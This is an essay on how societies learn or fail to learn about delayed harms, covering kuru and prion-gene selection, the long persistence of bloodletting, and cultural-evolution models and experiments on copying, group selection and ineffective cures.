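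The first step towards proving that kuru could be transmitted was a comparison with scrapie, a slow disease of sheep that scientists had already transmitted in experiments. In 1959 the veterinary pathologist William Hadlow saw pictures of brain tissue from kuru patients at an exhibition in London and noticed how much it resembled tissue from animals with scrapie. He wrote to Carleton Gajdusek, who led the kuru research, and suggested similar experiments. Earlier attempts with small laboratory animals had failed, so Gajdusek's team injected chimpanzees with brain tissue from patients and planned to watch them for ten years. The first chimpanzees fell ill after about 20 months, and the team published the result in 1966.

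By then the researchers also had records of patients' ages from before and after the custom ended. Alpers points out that the intervention came before the cause was known and helped to reveal it, which reversed the usual order. Scientists took about ten years to solve the problem, even with written records, microscopes and laboratory animals. The Fore had none of these, so their mistake about sorcery does not show that they reasoned badly.

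### Selection on the prion gene

While people argued about the cause of kuru, natural selection was favouring those whose genes made them more resistant to it. Everyone has two copies of the gene for the prion protein. At position 129, each copy specifies either methionine (M) or valine (V), so a person is MM, MV or VV. MV people resist prion diseases better and usually fall ill later if infected, probably because misfolding passes more easily between identical proteins. *Genetic susceptibility, evolution and the kuru epidemic* (Mead, Whitfield and colleagues, 2008) compared groups with different histories.

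| Group | People tested | MM | MV | VV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children with kuru | 48 | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Healthy women born before 1950 who had attended the funerals | 125 | 13% | 69% | 18% |
| Young Fore today | 282 | 18% | 48% | 33% |
| Young people from outside the kuru region | 631 | 23% | 49% | 28% |

Among the older women, 47 per cent of the gene copies were M. If the gene had no effect on survival, about 50 per cent of the women (2 × 0.47 × 0.53) should have had MV. In fact 69 per cent did, presumably because many women with MM or VV had died.

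This protection cannot spread to a whole population, because when both parents are MV, on average only half their children are MV, and the other half are MM or VV. So the share of young Fore who are MV is back at 48 per cent. The lasting change is small. V makes up 57 per cent of their gene copies, compared with 52 per cent outside the region.

One copy of a rarer variant, at position 127, seems to protect a person whatever the other copy is. Mead, Whitfield and colleagues (2009), in *A Novel Protective Prion Protein Variant that Colocalizes with Kuru Exposure*, found it only in people from the kuru region and never in a kuru patient. In the area of highest exposure, half of the surviving women with the vulnerable MM type carried it. According to *The powerful protective effect of G127V* (2015), a report of a talk by Collinge, the variant arose about ten generations ago and reached 7 per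 cent of gene copies in the worst-affected areas. That means roughly one person in seven carried it.

Ten generations is about 250 years, so the variant existed long before kuru. It may have been slightly more common in some families by chance when the epidemic began, and their children then survived more often. This could happen without anyone connecting the deaths with their cause. But selection could only spread a protective variant that already existed, and after thousands of deaths most people in even the worst-affected areas still lacked it.

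*Balancing selection at the prion protein gene consistent with prehistoric kurulike epidemics*, by the same research group, infers from the worldwide distribution of M and V that prehistoric people went through similar epidemics. In later work, the group suggests that cannibalism spread these epidemics. Another team, which sequenced a different part of the gene in other populations, rejected the group's argument and attributed the pattern to how the first group had chosen which variants to study.

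### Whether a few decades were long enough

Defenders of cultural evolution can object that kuru was not a fair test. Most South Fore villages had the disease for only 10 to 30 years before the government intervened. With an average delay of 12 years, that left time for one or two rounds of infection after the first. Vertical transmission and cultural group selection need many generations to work, so their failure to protect the South Fore is weak evidence of what they could do over a thousand years.

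The objection is weaker as a defence of faster processes. The South Fore had time to copy neighbours who ate their dead but refused to eat kuru victims. If the elders' accounts are right, those neighbours had changed their custom within a few decades at most, because they decided that a dead body could pass on kuru. The South Fore might eventually have done the same, since most of the North Fore also changed late, but the government ended the custom first.

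## Bloodletting: why a harmful treatment lasted two thousand years

European doctors had more than two thousand years to discover that bloodletting, the removal of blood from sick people, did most patients no good and sometimes killed them, while the South Fore had only a few decades to discover what caused kuru. The doctors also had writing, universities and a steady supply of patients. Someone who loses too much blood can die the same day, so neither a shortage of time nor a long delay before the harm appeared can explain why the practice lasted.

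### What doctors did to their patients

Greek doctors were bleeding patients by the fifth century BCE, though Hippocrates relied more on diet. Galen, a Greek physician in the Roman Empire, developed the most influential theory of bloodletting in the second century CE. He thought illness came from an imbalance among four fluids, or humours: blood, phlegm, black bile and yellow bile. He also believed that the body made blood and used it up, and that excess blood could stagnate. A doctor who saw signs of excess, such as fever or headache, would drain some blood. Galen varied the amount with the patient's age, the season and the place, and took more from sicker patients.

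Doctors usually opened a vein in the arm or neck, or applied leeches. In July 1824 a French sergeant fainted from loss of blood after being stabbed in the chest. The hospital immediately took another 570 millilitres to prevent inflammation, then 680 during the night and 285 early the next morning, and bled him five more times that day. Over the next few weeks the total reached 4.8 litres, plus about a litre taken by leeches. An adult's body holds only about five litres. The sergeant recovered, and his doctor wrote that the bleeding had saved his life.

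George Washington fell ill with a sore throat and trouble breathing in December 1799. His doctors removed three to four litres of blood in a day, according to Aird's *River of life letting blood*, and he died that evening. The infection might have killed him anyway.

A healthy adult can lose half a litre of blood, roughly what a donor gives, with little ill effect. A much larger loss lowers blood pressure until the organs no longer get enough oxygen. Repeated bleeding also causes anaemia, a serious burden for someone already fighting an infection. Bloodletting does help in a few uncommon diseases for which doctors still use it, including haemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron, and polycythaemia vera, in which it makes too many red blood cells. But nineteenth-century doctors bled people for well over a hundred conditions, from acne to plague.

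### Why experience did not correct them

Most people with a fever get better whatever the doctor does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 in every 100 patients would die untreated and that bleeding raises this to 25. A doctor who bleeds everyone sees 75 in every 100 recover. He cannot tell which five of the 25 who died would have lived if he had left them alone.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size by the usual statistical standard, he would need to follow about 1,100 patients he had bled and 1,100 similar patients he had not. Hardly any doctor had a group of untreated patients with the same disease, because bleeding was the normal treatment.

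A doctor might still have noticed that the patients he bled most were the likeliest to die. But he had bled them most because they were the sickest, so he had a good reason not to blame the treatment. A modern researcher would raise the same objection. People also tend to call a doctor when they feel at their worst, and many would have improved anyway.

The first visible effects of bleeding also misled doctors by encouraging them to do more of it, whereas cassava's bitterness warns people that it is dangerous. A flushed, restless patient who loses enough blood becomes pale and quiet, which can look like relief. Many doctors thought fainting was a good sign and bled patients until they began to faint.

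Copying successful doctors would not have solved the problem, because doctors who bled patients heavily could also point to many recoveries. In some models, useless cures even spread because patients stay ill and keep using them for longer, which gives other people more chances to see the cure in use.

### How retelling can favour one version

Practices can drift towards forms that people find intuitive or memorable, a process called cultural attraction. This can explain why people kept bleeding the sick even if nobody learned from the results. A simple model shows how the drift can work.

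Take two versions of a story about a headache. In one, the healer cuts the patient's forehead; in the other, he cuts the foot. Suppose that each time someone retells the foot version, there is a 20 per cent chance that the cut moves to the forehead, while the forehead version has only a 5 per cent chance of changing to the foot. If p is the share of stories with the cut on the forehead, the share after one more retelling is:

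p′ = 0.95p + 0.20(1 − p)

The share of stories with the cut on the forehead, p, stops changing at 0.8, when as many stories switch away from the forehead version as switch to it. If everyone starts with the foot version, 61 per cent of stories have the cut on the forehead after five retellings and about 75 per cent after ten. If everyone starts with the forehead version, the share falls towards 80 per cent. This happens even if nobody checks whether the headache went away or prefers one storyteller to another.

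Attraction and selective copying can also work together, because people may both remember an appealing version more easily and be more likely to choose it.

### Bloodletting in unrelated societies

Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015), in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, compared three explanations for the practice: that it worked, that respected ancient doctors had recommended it, and that people find it intuitively attractive. They first searched the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies, and found therapeutic bloodletting in 60 cultures across every inhabited continent.

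Many of those cultures could have learned bloodletting from one another, so the researchers checked a standard sample that takes one culture from each of 60 regions of the world. They found bloodletting in 15 of them, so people probably invented the practice many times. The other three-quarters of the sample had no recorded bloodletting, so the idea may be attractive, but people do not always arrive at it or keep it. Some ethnographers may also have left it out of their accounts.

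Fourteen cultures had detailed descriptions of bloodletting. In 10, people said it removed "bad blood". In 11, healers at least sometimes cut the part of the body that hurt. Patients never did the cutting themselves, and none of the records described bloodletting as a treatment for witchcraft, although witchcraft is a common explanation for illness. The healer who bled Fore patients for kuru and also told them where to look for the sorcerer seems to be a partial exception.

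People easily grasp the idea that something bad inside the body is causing pain and that a cut at the painful spot will let it out. Miton and colleagues argue that features of human thinking like this made bloodletting attractive. They reason that medical benefit can't explain its success, because societies used it for too many different illnesses and in too many different ways. Western medical authority can't explain its use in societies that had no contact with Western doctors.

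They then ran three experiments with transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. The participants were Americans, whose society no longer uses bloodletting as a general treatment. In the first two experiments, stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common therapies. The versions that did best were also the most common around the world. When participants retold a story, they were much more likely to move the healer's cut to the painful spot than away from it.

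The third experiment started with a story about someone who was cut by accident. As people retold it, the accident could turn into a treatment. This suggests how bloodletting might begin without anyone inventing it. A sick person cuts himself by accident and gets better for other reasons, and as his neighbours retell the story, they gradually come to say he did it to get well.

Although Americans do not practise bloodletting, they have heard of it. A participant who read about an ill person bleeding and then recovering may have recognised the treatment and filled in the rest from memory. Memory is less likely to explain why the cut moved towards the painful spot in the stories. Americans are more likely to know the European version, in which doctors often cut elsewhere, so memory alone would have moved the cut away from that spot.

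The experiments also measured what people remember and repeat, which is only part of what a medical practice needs to survive. Bloodletting needed patients to agree to be cut, which is much harder than retelling a story about it.

### Grey plants and coloured plants

Saral, Singh and colleagues, in *The emergence and cultural persistence of ineffective solutions*, tested whether an appealing idea could hold back improvement even when people were paid for good results and could see how well others had done. They recruited 480 people online and gave them a virtual field of nine plants. Participants could feed the plants up to 16 units of nutrient, choosing among blue, which cost 2 points a unit, yellow, which cost 6, and red, which cost 10. The score for each trial was:

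Score = 72 + (a random number from 60 to 100) × (number of plants fed) − (cost of nutrients)

The colour of the nutrient made no difference to a plant's output, and a second unit on the same plant did not increase it. The best solution was therefore one blue unit per plant, which scored 774 on average. Participants knew that chance affected the score, but not what else determined it.

Participants played in chains of four generations, with three people in each. Everyone had six trials and then wrote a piece of advice. People in later generations saw the final scores and advice of the three people in the previous generation and picked one to learn from. They could then see that person's solution throughout the game.

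In half the chains, people saw only grey plants. In the other half, they saw the same plants in blue, yellow, red, green, purple and orange, which encouraged them to match nutrients to plants by colour and to mix nutrients for the other colours, such as blue and red for a purple plant. This "mix-and-match" solution cost about five times as much as the best one and would score about 694 on average.

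Scores rose by about 17 points a generation with grey plants. With coloured plants they rose by about 3, too little to distinguish from no change. The difference between the two trends was only just statistically significant for scores. It was much clearer for costs, which fell by about 5.5 points a generation with grey plants and did not fall with coloured ones.

Saral and colleagues had also wrongly predicted that people with coloured plants would pay less attention to scores when choosing whom to learn from. Participants chose the highest scorer 72 per cent of the time with grey plants and 78 per cent with coloured ones. Copying the successful was not enough when the plants were coloured, but it was still useful, since an earlier version of the experiment that hid other people's scores produced no significant improvement with either kind of plant.

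Their explanation is that the appeal of matching colours led people to try fewer alternatives. Over six trials, participants tried an average of 5.4 different solutions with grey plants and 4.6 with coloured ones. With coloured plants, a single solution made up 38 of the 240 that people passed on, whereas no solution appeared more than seven times with grey plants. If all three people in a generation have matched colours, the next person can choose the highest scorer and still learn to match colours.

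This explanation is plausible, but it comes from analyses the researchers had not planned. The researchers also suggest that inherited advice made the problem worse by steering each generation towards the same idea. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues had reported a similar effect from an earlier experiment in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*. But among participants with coloured plants, those who inherited a mix-and-match solution did not explore significantly less than the others. The colours may have influenced each new participant directly, whatever the previous generation had said.

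Luck also made mistakes hard to detect. People chose whom to learn from based on a single trial, and under the scoring formula the best solution would beat mix-and-match in only about 70 per cent of single-trial comparisons. Luck affected scores just as much with grey plants, so it cannot explain the difference between the groups, but it would have helped a wasteful solution survive once most people were using it.

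Participants may also have matched colours because they were playing a game. Colours do mean something in many video games, so it is sensible to guess that a designer chose them for a reason. A sick person has no such reason to expect an illness to follow an intuitive pattern. The experiment also lasted four short generations and cost people only a little money, so it provides little evidence about how long an appealing solution would survive if it were killing people.

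The manuscript is undated and seems to be another version of *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (2026). No journal appears to have published it. Derex is one of the team, but his list of publications, which runs to 2025, does not include it.

Doctors searched in a similarly narrow way when they argued for centuries about which vein to open and on what day. Ibn Sina's eleventh-century *Canon of Medicine* recommended bleeding on the side opposite the disease, while the sixteenth-century French anatomist Jacobus Sylvius preferred the same side. Comparing the results of two ways of bleeding could never have shown them that it was better not to bleed.

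### Authority, fees and comfort

Prestige mattered in Europe, where doctors learned from Galen's books for well over a thousand years, but it does not explain why they took up his advice to bleed patients so much more eagerly than the treatments other respected physicians recommended. Hippocrates generally preferred to change a patient's diet. The Greek physician Erasistratus, who also thought that excess blood caused disease, recommended starting with exercise, sweating and less food.

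Morin (2011), in *When does psychology drive culture?*, tries to reconcile authority with attraction. He argues that an idea's appeal matters most when a tradition passes through many people who each reach only a few others, because an unappealing idea then has many chances to disappear. Authority can spread a less intuitive idea if one source reaches a large audience. His example is Erasmus's popular Renaissance guide to manners. Most of its rules against disgusting behaviour have survived, while most of its other rules have not. Morin expects that this difference would have been harder to see soon after publication, because Erasmus's fame would have supported all the rules.

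The geography of bloodletting fits this argument. Europe is the only continent where Miton and colleagues found more cases of bleeding away from the painful spot than at it. Europeans also had Galen's books, medical schools and, from the sixteenth century, printed manuals showing where to cut. Attraction may explain why bleeding people seemed like a good idea in so many places, and authority may explain why Europeans did it in such complicated ways and for so long. However, the comparison rests on few cultures.

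Doctors also had a financial reason to bleed people. It was easier to charge for opening a vein than for advising a patient to wait, and bleeding showed that the doctor had done something. This helps explain why doctors offered an active treatment, but not why they chose bleeding, since they could also charge for purges and potions. Patients wanted to be bled too, and Washington asked for it himself.

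Some patients probably felt better because they expected to. This placebo effect would have rewarded them immediately and made them likely to recommend the treatment. It would not explain why they expected bleeding in particular to help, but attraction or authority could.

An idea can also be effective but unattractive. *Talk by Helena Miton* contrasts bloodletting with vaccination, which works but meets resistance from many people, partly because of how they think about health. The Tukanoans' two-day wait had the advantage that it made bread people liked.

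### How doctors gave it up

William Harvey showed in 1628 that blood circulates around the body, which contradicted Galen's account of how it could stagnate. Doctors went on bleeding patients for more than two hundred years afterward, so the practice cannot have depended much on that part of Galen's theory.

In 1816 Alexander Hamilton, a Scottish army surgeon, described a much more direct test. He wrote that he and two colleagues had taken turns admitting 366 sick soldiers, so that each treated a third of them. Hamilton and one colleague never bled anyone and lost six patients between them, or 2.5 per cent. The third surgeon used bleeding and lost 35, or about 29 per cent. If the figures were real, a careful doctor could have discovered the harm with a few dozen patients in each group. Historians doubt that the trial happened as Hamilton described it, and his account attracted little attention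 at the time.

Pierre Louis, a doctor in Paris, had more influence. He promoted what he called the numerical method, which meant counting the outcomes of many patients with the same disease instead of relying on memorable cases. In work published in 1835 he examined 77 patients with pneumonia. All had been bled, so he compared the 41 whose doctors had started in the first four days of illness with the 36 whose doctors had started later. Survivors in the early group recovered about three days sooner than those in the late group. But 18 of the 41 patients in the early group died (44 per cent), compared with nine of the 36 in the late group (25 per cent).

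With so few patients, the difference in deaths could have been chance. The comparison was also biased against early bleeding, because patients had to survive until the fifth day to be in the late group. Louis had bled all his patients, so he could not show that bleeding was useless. He concluded that it did much less good than doctors believed, but he did not give it up entirely. His lasting contribution was to make doctors argue about groups of patients.

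Many doctors disliked the idea. François Broussais, a rival in Paris who prescribed up to fifty leeches at a time, opposed Louis. France was importing about 40 million leeches a year in the 1830s. Another man's figures did not persuade other doctors to abandon a treatment that tradition and their own experience supported. They were stubborn, but Louis's figures were weak enough to leave room for doubt.

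Doctors in Edinburgh had largely stopped bleeding patients by the middle of the nineteenth century, before they agreed on why. John Hughes Bennett, a physician, said the practice had declined because it did not work. His older colleague William Alison argued that diseases themselves had changed, so bleeding had been right for earlier patients but was wrong for new ones. Under Alison's theory, doctors could change their treatment without admitting that they had harmed anyone. The theory was also hard to disprove, because nobody could go back and treat the earlier patients differently.

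Some prominent doctors still defended bloodletting in the 1880s, including William Osler, who wrote one of the leading medical textbooks of the time. The book's 1923 edition, published after his death, still recommended it.

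## Whether copying the successful can detect a harm that appears years later

Doctors usually knew within weeks whether a patient they had bled would live, but copying one another did not correct their mistake. When a harm takes ten years to appear, learners have even less evidence. Copying people who are visibly doing better can still favour a protective practice under some conditions, which a simple model with invented numbers can illustrate.

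### A small cost now and a larger harm later

Suppose that soaking a poisonous root costs a cook c today, in time and effort, and saves her from a harm that will eventually cost her h. Learners drift towards the habits of people who seem better off, and the bigger the difference, the more they drift. Let v be the share of the eventual harm that already shows in the people they watch. Careless cooks look better off by c, because they have more free time, and worse off by hv. The careful practice spreads only if

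hv > c

Suppose wellbeing runs from 0 to 100, c is 2, h is 20, and the harm builds up steadily between ages 30 and 60.

| Age of the people copied | v | Careful cooks' wellbeing | Careless cooks' wellbeing | Practice that spreads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0 | 98 | 100 | Careless |
| 33 | 0.1 | 98 | 98 | Neither |
| 45 | 0.5 | 98 | 90 | Careful |
| 60 | 1 | 98 | 80 | Careful |

Nobody in this example needs to know what causes the harm. A girl notices that some of the old women are still strong, cooks the way they do, and picks up the soak along with their other habits. She can watch the young too. If the people she watches are either 60 or 25, v is the share who are 60, so anything over one in ten is enough. The "wise women" of Yasawa were good people to copy in this respect because most were old enough to have seen how their children turned out.

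Copying elders has weaknesses too. If the harm kills people, its worst victims won't be among the old women a girl can watch, and the careless cooks who survive may look well. But the deaths also raise the share of careful cooks among the elders. Suppose half of all young women soak the root, and 20 in every 100 who don't soak it die before they are 60. Careful cooks then make up 56 per cent of the elders, so a girl who copied an old woman at random would be slightly more likely than not to learn to soak the root.

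An elder's health also reflects how she cooked for the past forty years, which may not be how she cooks now. If a village has recently adopted a shortcut, its old women may use it while still healthy from years of using the longer method, so copying them would spread the shortcut for a decade or two.

The condition hv > c also depends on learners responding to the size of a difference. Suppose the harm strikes only three careless cooks in 100 but takes 100 points from each. The average harm is 3, which is more than the cost of 2, and all of it is visible among elders. But if a girl compares one careful and one careless elder and copies whichever looks better off, she will copy the careless one 97 times in 100. The soak would disappear even though it is worth doing. It survives only if seeing a crippled neighbour affects learners far more than seeing one with a free afternoon. People may well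 react this way, but the model depends on that assumption.

### How many people it takes to see a difference

Suppose a disease affects no careful cooks but 3 per cent of careless ones, a typical rate for konzo in affected areas. Researchers conventionally accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20 per cent risk of missing one that is. To meet that standard here, they would need about 250 cooks in each group. The villages on Yasawa had between 100 and 250 inhabitants, including children.

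| Share of careless cooks who fall ill | Cooks needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | about 780 |
| 3% | about 250 |
| 10% | about 75 |
| 30% | about 20 |

These figures assume that careful cooks never get the disease. If 2 per cent of them had a similar illness for other reasons, and 5 per cent of careless cooks were ill, the difference would still be three percentage points, but detecting it would take about 590 cooks in each group. In a village with 30 careless cooks and a disease rate of 3 per cent among them, there is a 40 per cent chance that none of them is ill.

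Villagers can come to adopt the better practice without evidence that would satisfy a researcher, if enough of them slightly prefer it for long enough. Suppose each girl compares one careful and one careless elder, copies the healthier, and chooses at random if both are well. This ignores the effort of soaking. At a disease rate of 3 per cent, she chooses the careful method 51.5 per cent of the time. Repeated every generation in a large population, that would take the practice from 1 per cent of cooks to 99 per cent in about 306 generations. If she could compare ten careful elders with ten careless ones, she would choose the careful method 63 per cent of the time, but she couldn't find ten careful elders while the practice was still rare.

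In a small village, luck can easily outweigh such a weak preference. A standard formula from population genetics gives one woman's innovation about a 7 per cent chance of eventually spreading to all 30 cooks, given the 51.5 per cent preference. A step that makes no difference to anyone's health has about a 3 per cent chance.

### How long it takes if daughters copy their mothers

Vertical transmission requires no comparison between people. If careful families raise a fraction s more surviving children than careless ones, the ratio of careful to careless cooks grows by that fraction each generation. Going from 1 per cent to 99 per cent means going from a ratio of 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase. For small values of s this takes about

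9.2 / s generations

| Survival advantage, s | Generations from 1% to 99% | Years, at 25 per generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 92 | 2,300 |
| 0.03 | 306 | 7,700 |
| 0.006 | about 1,500 | about 38,000 |

A disease like konzo would produce roughly the last row if it struck 3 per cent of children in careless families, killed a fifth of those it struck and had no other effect on family size. Amazonian farmers have had cassava for about 10,000 years, long enough for the first two rows but not the third. People in much of the African interior have had it for about ten generations. Even with an advantage of 0.1, a practice that began with 1 per cent of families would have reached less than 3 per cent in that time.

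The calculation also assumes that every daughter keeps her mother's method, although a tedious step with no visible benefit is an obvious one to drop. If one daughter in 100 drops it each generation and nobody takes it up again, a practice with an advantage of 0.03 levels off at about 66 per cent, where the losses cancel the gains, and never reaches 99 per cent. If three in 100 drop it, it doesn't spread at all, and a practice with a smaller benefit has to be copied even more faithfully to spread.

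### Competition between groups in New Guinea

Cultural group selection might do better, since it can act on the combined health of a whole community. How fast it works depends on how often groups disappear, which Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated in 1995 from ethnographies of New Guinea, where clans often fought one another. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that they found 18 per cent of Mae Enga clans disappeared in a 25-year generation, and that the rate across the peoples they studied ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7.

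These rates limit how fast clan extinction alone could spread a practice. The table shows how many generations a practice would need to spread from 1 to 99 per cent of clans, depending on how many extinctions it prevents among the clans that have it, if surviving clans replace extinct ones in proportion to their numbers and clans never change their own habits.

| Clans lost per generation | Practice prevents all extinctions | Prevents half | Prevents a tenth |
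| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6% | 570 | 1,140 | 5,700 |
| 16.7% | 50 | 96 | 460 |
| 31.3% | 24 | 45 | 210 |

Even at the highest rate, a practice that made clans indestructible would take about 600 years to spread. Protection from a slow poison would help a clan much less. Having 3 per cent of its adults lame makes a clan slightly weaker in war, but numbers, allies and luck probably matter much more, so the last column is the most realistic and may still overstate the benefit.

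Most members of a defeated clan also survive the war, then flee and join other clans, as Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*. They take their genes with them, so selection between groups has little effect on genes. They could also bring their careless cooking. Richerson and colleagues think culture is less vulnerable to this mixing, because newcomers tend to adopt the majority's habits and the hosts punish those who don't. That seems reasonable for rules about sharing food or fighting, but less certain for a step that a woman carries out in her own kitchen, unless skipping it spoils the meal.

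Turchin's explanation of why New Guinea never developed large states raises a more serious difficulty. The clans that destroyed one another mostly belonged to the same people and spoke the same language. Whole peoples rarely disappeared, which is why the island still has more than a thousand languages. If neighbouring clans also prepared their food in the same way, a war between them could not favour one method over another. Groups that differed enough for selection to act on hardly ever replaced each other.

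The New Guinea records contain little information about the winning clans' practices. Richerson and colleagues give the Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-herding peoples in what is now South Sudan, as an example of a practice that did spread through conflict. Nuer customs about marriage payments helped hold together larger tribes, which could send more men into a fight. The Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and absorbed many of them. This suggests that competition between groups can spread a custom fairly quickly when the custom makes a large difference to who wins. It is much less likely to spread a custom whose benefit is a few healthier people in late middle age.

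### Cures that spread because they don't work

The learners discussed so far have had at least some tendency to choose the better practice. People may instead copy whatever they see most often. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, show that this can favour useless cures, because people who stay ill spend longer using the treatment where others can see it.

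In their model, a sick person tries a treatment and others who see it take it up at a steady rate. The patient stops displaying it when she recovers, gives up on it or dies. The better it works, the less likely she is to give up on it, but the sooner she recovers. Tanaka and colleagues measure a treatment's success by the average number of people who adopt it directly from one user. When people display it only while they are ill, this number is

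w = a / (d + g + r)

Here a is the number of people a patient converts per year, d is the death rate, g is the rate at which patients give up the treatment and r is the rate at which they recover. In the main example, a patient converts 12 people a year and, without effective treatment, recovers in two months on average. Someone using a useless treatment gives up after six months on average if she hasn't recovered first.

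With their standard values, their formulas give the following results. In the fourth column, people who have recovered keep recommending the treatment, but at a tenth of the rate. In the fifth, they stop recommending it when they recover, but the illness returns after six months on average.

| Effect of the treatment | Average length of illness | Converts, if shown only while ill | Converts, if also shown after recovery | Converts, if the illness returns |
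| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves the recovery rate | 4 months | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| None | 2 months | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Raises the recovery rate by half | 1.3 months | 1.3 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Doubles the recovery rate | 1 month | 0.99 | 11.3 | 15.4 |

A treatment needs more than one convert per user to keep spreading. In the third column, the useless treatment spreads best and the most effective one slowly dies out. The peak falls exactly on "none" because Tanaka and colleagues set the rate of giving up to put it there. If people give up more readily, the peak moves towards treatments that work. If they are very persistent, perhaps because custom supports the remedy, it moves towards treatments that slow recovery.

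The other two columns show how easily the result changes. If people who have recovered mention their treatment even occasionally, the most effective one spreads much more than the others, since a satisfied patient may keep recommending it for years. It also spreads most if the illness recurs, because the patient uses it again each time. Useless treatments should therefore spread best for illnesses that people get once and then stop talking about.

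Tanaka and colleagues also assume that people do not favour treatments that worked for others. They argue that an observer can seldom tell whether another patient had the same illness or would have recovered anyway. This is plausible, but the evidence they cite that people copy without regard to results comes from pottery designs, babies' names and breeds of dog, where a bad choice does little harm. They accept that if people strongly preferred effective cures, only effective cures would spread.

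They find that preventive treatments spread less readily than others, because people who stay well have fewer occasions to display the treatment. This obstacle hardly applies to soaking a root, because healthy women do it in full view all year. The problem with soaking is that a cook who has always been well can't tell from another healthy year whether it works, whereas a patient can judge a cure by whether she gets better.

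Tanaka and colleagues suggest that people should be better at choosing foods and ways of preparing them than at choosing medicines. Hunger returns every day, and anyone can see whether a meal satisfied it. This suggests that people can refine a recipe for its taste or yield, but detecting a poison that acts over ten years is more like judging a medicine.

### Giving credit to whatever came last

*The Cultural Evolution of Medical Technologies* (Hong, 2023) describes a different mistake. People who don't recover quickly often try another treatment, and when they get better, they credit the last one they tried. In Hong's fieldwork among the Nuosu of south-west China, many people had gone to a hospital first and then to a traditional healer. They praised the healer and mentioned the hospital only when he asked.

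In Hong's basic model, everyone knows two treatments and eventually recovers. Each person tries one, waits for a fixed time and switches if she is still ill. She then credits whichever treatment she was using when she recovered. Newcomers ask the previous generation which treatment works and try that one first. Let A be the share of people who recover within the waiting time on the better treatment, and B the share who do so on the worse one. The share of people who believe in the better treatment settles at

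(1 − B) / [(1 − A) + (1 − B)]

In one of Hong's examples, people recover after an average of 5 days on the better treatment and 10 on the worse one, with a standard deviation of 2 days for each. (Hong doesn't give a unit of time, but days make the example easier to follow.) The table applies the formula to different waiting times.

| Days people wait before switching | Recover in time on the better treatment | Recover in time on the worse treatment | Final share who credit the better treatment |
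| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7% | almost none | 52% |
| 4 | 31% | 0.1% | 59% |
| 6 | 69% | 2% | 76% |
| 8 | 93% | 16% | 93% |

When people are impatient, nearly everyone switches treatments. Those who began with the better treatment credit the worse one, and vice versa. As the better treatment's reputation grows, more people try it first, so more people end up crediting something else.

Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. Hong also simulated populations in which a newcomer knows only about treatments that the people she asks believe in. When people were patient and the treatments differed only slightly, the worse one disappeared completely if each newcomer asked three people, but not quite if each asked seven. Someone who asks more people is more likely to hear about the worse treatment, and so to be able to switch to it when she loses patience with the better one.

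The model is about cures, but its formula also applies to any effect that takes longer to appear than people are willing to wait. A and B then both approach zero, and the result approaches one half, however much better one treatment is. People can mistake the cause of a harm in the same way. Konzo sometimes starts during a long walk, and anyone who blames the most recent event will blame the walk rather than several weeks of badly prepared cassava.

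Hong probably oversimplifies by assuming that people judge causes only by timing. He notes that people rely on timing mostly when they have no reason to expect a delay. A farmer who sows in spring and harvests in autumn doesn't credit the harvest to whatever he did the day before. A community that already believed some foods did slow damage might do better than Hong's formula suggests, though it could also blame the wrong food. Effects are much easier to detect when they appear quickly. When Western doctors brought eye surgery to southern China in the late nineteenth century, patients could tell almost at once that it helped, and the surgery quickly displaced local treatments.

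Belief can also make a new practice look worse than an established one. Hong's *The Population Dynamics of Placebo Effect* models treatments that work more often for people who trust them. People trust a treatment more when they see others using it and recovering. With one set of illustrative values, a treatment that works for 30 per cent of sceptics works for 93 per cent of people once everyone trusts it. A new treatment that worked for 50 per cent of sceptics would be better in itself but would look much worse at first. Hong finds that the placebo effect mostly slows the spread of new treatments, although it can occasionally help a superior one.

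### Experiments on improvement without understanding

The best-known experimental evidence that people can improve a technology without understanding it is a 2019 study by Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues. Participants moved weights along the spokes of a wheel, and each could see what the previous person had tried. The wheels got faster along the chain, but participants' understanding of the physics did not improve. The critics' points about school physics and about how understanding speeds up improvement don't contradict this finding, because understanding can help without being necessary.

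A bigger limitation for late harms is that participants saw each wheel's speed as soon as it had rolled down the track. In the model, this means v was 1 from the start. The wheel study is therefore evidence that people can copy and refine what works once they can see that it works, but it did not test whether they could do this if the result came years later.

Most experiments of this kind have the same limitation. Saral and colleagues note that researchers nearly always give participants immediate and accurate results. As an exception, they cite an experiment by Caldwell and Millen (2010) in which unpredictable results made groups hold more closely to their own traditions. But late results pose a different problem, because people can average out luck over repeated tries only once they have seen the results.

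Their plant-feeding experiment shows how noise can hide a small loss even without any delay. Participants with grey plants kept using most of their 16 units of nutrient, although nine were enough. Seven spare units of the nutrient with the smallest point deduction lowered a score by only 14 points, while luck could change it by up to 360. In a single comparison, the thriftier solution would score higher only about 54 per cent of the time.

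An experiment could test the effect of delay. Participants might play a twenty-round game where a shortcut saves a few points each round but brings a large penalty after round 15. In some groups, newcomers could copy only players in their fifth round, while in others they could also copy players who had finished. If the model is right, the shortcut should spread in the first kind of group and die out in the second, even if nobody works out what caused the penalty. Varying the share of players who suffer the penalty would show how rare a harm can be before people stop learning from it.

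### Which late harms people could learn to avoid

The model can also include a benefit that people notice immediately. If the careful practice gives its user something at once, such as better bread, and this is worth b, the practice spreads when

b + hv > c

If b is greater than c, the practice spreads even when v is zero, and the delay doesn't matter. But the better taste of the Tukanoans' sour bread, for example, favors only as much waiting as the taste requires. Any further waiting has to spread because of hv alone.

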